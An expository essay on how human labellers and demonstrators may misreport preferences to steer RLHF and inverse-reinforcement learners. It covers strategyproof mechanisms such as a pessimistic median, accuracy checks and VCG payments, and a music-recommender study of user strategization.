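The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if a voting rule has at least three possible winners and nobody can gain by lying, one voter decides the outcome. Gibbard extended the result to rules that involve chance. If nobody can gain by lying under such a rule, it must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on one person's vote or consider only two fixed options.

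Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof RLHF method with k labellers can be limited to 1/k of the best possible total reward. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. All ten also share a second choice, which each values at almost 1. The second choice is worth nearly 10 in total, but a method that chooses one person's favourite gets a total of only about 1.

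Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, apply Gibbard's theorem to a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and tries to maximise their total reward. They found an efficient way to compute good lies for a common type of IRL, which matches the average of the demonstrations, although they had hoped this might be too hard. As with the false thermostat request, a person multiplies the result they want by the number of people, subtracts what the others demonstrated, and demonstrates something as close as possible to the remainder.

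Whether a person gains by misleading the learner depends on what their partner values. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, an earlier version of the work, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) found that a person in a simulated grid did best by being honest when their partner valued one of the same features, but did better by distorting their demonstration when the partner valued only a different feature.

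Even honest demonstrations may not reveal a good compromise. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total value, but each person would demonstrate their own favorite instead.

Fickinger and colleagues propose to reduce lying by having people experience the results of their own demonstrations. Suppose three people vote on options A, B and C, with ties broken at random. One of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for B and C. An honest vote for A produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for B guarantees 0.4. Now suppose each person votes by using an option, and cares as much about that experience as about the final result. An honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, which is more than the 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from lying. For this voting rule, the change reduces the share of possible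 preferences that can make lying worthwhile from 1/3 to 1/9.

If the demonstration itself matters enough to the person, honesty is always best. In one simulation, however, the person had to care about the demonstration over 100 times as much as about the robot's later behaviour. Most robots are useful because their later behaviour matters more than the demonstration. In the paperclip example, the person made two items and the robot made 90 or more.

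### A median with a margin of error

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the impossibility result by adding assumptions. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates), has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's feature weights separately from their votes, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature. The margins of error leave a range of possible medians.
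3. Score each policy using the medians in that range that are least favourable to it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The method assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that labellers who lie still vote according to the Bradley-Terry model, but with false weights. It also assumes that the learner can adjust every feature independently. A labeller who wants more detail then can't gain by asking for less, and exaggerating doesn't move the median further. The example with two answers violates this assumption, because the learner can add detail only by giving up warmth. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of trade-off that let a labeller gain by lying there.

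If the learner knew everybody's reported weights exactly, honesty would be the best policy. With a limited number of votes, estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most

C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and C is a constant. The number κ is larger when a labeller's comparisons say little about some of the policies the learner could choose. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, if the new ones cover the policies equally well.

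Protection from lying has a price in policy quality. The policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

C₁ · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C₂ · κ* · k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second comes from estimation error and grows with k. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of labellers requires four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term constant, or eight times as many in total. The extra factor of k remains even if all the labellers want the same thing and nobody has a reason to lie.

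The first term also relies on the median of many labellers' weights being close to the mean, which may fail if preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3. The mean is 0.6, so the best policy includes as much of the feature as possible. The median is −1, so the method includes as little as possible, and recruiting more labellers from the same population won't help.

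### Votes, checks and payments

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe every strategyproof method as giving each person a menu of model behaviours that depends only on other people's reports, then deploying a behaviour that is each person's favourite on their own menu. One such method follows a labeller picked at random. Another holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face. In these votes, people can express only which option they prefer, not how strongly, so they have nothing to exaggerate, but 51 people with a slight preference can outvote 49 who care a great deal. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the method receives people's preferences directly, so they leave out the estimation errors that complicate the median.

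If somebody can check the answers later, the learner can reward accuracy. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider drivers who judge which of two AI-generated traffic reports is right. Road sensors later reveal the truth, and the platform gives more weight to drivers who were accurate. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is each driver's best strategy under this system, and that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the platform uses a median instead, the average loss doesn't shrink to zero, because the most accurate driver never gets full credit. The approach needs a correct answer to check against, so it doesn't work for judgments such as which of two poems is better.

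A third approach, which economists call a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges people for the harm their reports do to others. In the total-reward example, labeller 1's lie reduces labeller 2's reward by 1/2. If labeller 1 has to pay that amount, they end up with 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 by lying, compared with 1/2 and no charge if they report honestly. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses such payments to allocate resources among people who give comparisons instead of exact costs. The approach requires money and reward to be measured on a common scale, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

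### Users who steer recommendations

In a personal recommender, users' signals mainly affect their own recommendations, so they have less reason to exaggerate at other people's expense, but they may still choose signals to influence what they are shown later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* tested this with a custom music player. The researchers recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, who each listened to random songs in two five-minute sessions.

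Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest neither. Separately, at the start of the study, they told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Everyone's songs came from the same random pool, so differences between the groups had to come from what people believed.

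People who heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard about listening time. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more within five seconds.

Surprisingly, the two effects did not reinforce each other. If people responded to the description in order to get better recommendations, the description should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. The researchers suggest that participants brought habits from other platforms. Some may have done what the instructions seemed to call for, but that can't explain why people who were told about listening time gave fewer ratings, since their instructions didn't mention ratings.

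Most of this behaviour looks like teaching, because people sent more of the signals they thought the algorithm would use. However, the experiment counted ratings without checking whether they were sincere. In a survey afterwards, one participant said they gave a "like" to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk music. The rating was false, but a learner that treated it as a request for punk would have served this person well. Another participant gave "likes" to things they disliked on YouTube to stay unpredictable, which is closer to misleading the system.

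Whether such signals count as misreporting depends on the designer's aim. A listener might ignore a song they enjoy to avoid a feed full of similar ones. This helps a designer who wants satisfied listeners but hinders one who wants to maximise listening time.

About 47% of participants reported strategic behaviour on their own platforms, 28% reported none, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the 47%, and because the survey question gave examples of strategic behaviour.

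### Why teaching and misreporting need different responses

Teachers and misreporters both choose signals for their effect, so a test that shows people responding to a learner can't distinguish teachers from misreporters. Each round of teaching in the lawn example made a walk on the pavement more informative, but in the office, requests become less informative as people respond to one another. If the thermostat accepts requests from 10 to 30 degrees, the three colleagues end up asking for 10, 20 and 30, and none can gain by changing their request. The office stays at 20, but the learner can no longer tell whether the third colleague wants 22 or 29.

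A learner that expects teaching should infer more from a signal, but it cannot recover what the third colleague left out from "30", however it interprets the number. If the learner discounts high requests, people who want more warmth will ask for higher temperatures until they reach the limit. Using the median request removes the reason to exaggerate, which is why remedies for misreporting usually change how the learner combines or rewards reports.

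A learner built for teachers can be misled because it draws strong conclusions from deliberate signals. A neighbour who wants to keep the robot off a lawn where walking is allowed only has to take the pavement. With the earlier payoffs for crossing (a gain of 3 or a loss of 1), the literal learner still crosses, but the pedagogic learner becomes certain that the grass is forbidden and stays off. The literal learner can also be misled, since someone who walks on forbidden grass would convince both learners that it is allowed.

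High stakes can encourage both teaching and misleading. People will give up some reward during a demonstration to teach a robot that will do a lot of work for them later, and people with conflicting aims will do the same to mislead it. A designer therefore has to ask whose interests the learner serves before trusting a demonstration more because the person gave up reward to make it.

### Do paid labellers misreport for influence?

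There is little evidence that paid labellers mislead the learner for their own gain. Hao and Duan write that workers may misreport to gain influence or payment, but their examples are weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who lie on screening questions to get better-paid tasks. The forecasters aren't labelling a chatbot's answers, and the Mechanical Turk workers are after money rather than influence over a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise only the possibility that labellers reinforce narratives they favour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated.

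The studies cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closer to deliberate distortion, because annotators changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI. But people who want to instil a norm may think they are helping the designer. Unpaid users provided a clearer case in 2016, when pranksters took less than a day to train Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues use this as an example of people feeding a learner extreme inputs to shift its behaviour.

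Ordinary paid labellers have less incentive to mislead. If a labeller is one of hundreds, doesn't know how the developer combines the votes and may never use the model, they have little to gain from steering it. They can earn more per hour by clicking quickly, so carelessness is the more likely problem, though this is inferred from their incentives and not measured.

Careless labellers distort the data differently from labellers who mislead on purpose. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A. If a random fifth of all labellers click at random without reading, A's share falls to 58% and it still wins. If the same fifth always vote for B, A's share falls to 48% and it loses.

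Quality checks may catch careless labellers but miss those who lie selectively. *Users as Annotators* (2025) judges people's reliability by how they choose between answers from two models, one known to be better. Someone who votes honestly on most questions but lies about one political topic could pass this check. A designer could look for such people by telling a random half of the labellers that their votes will shape a model, then comparing the two halves topic by topic. Telling them might change how often they click carelessly, but it shouldn't make careless clicks favour one side of a dispute.
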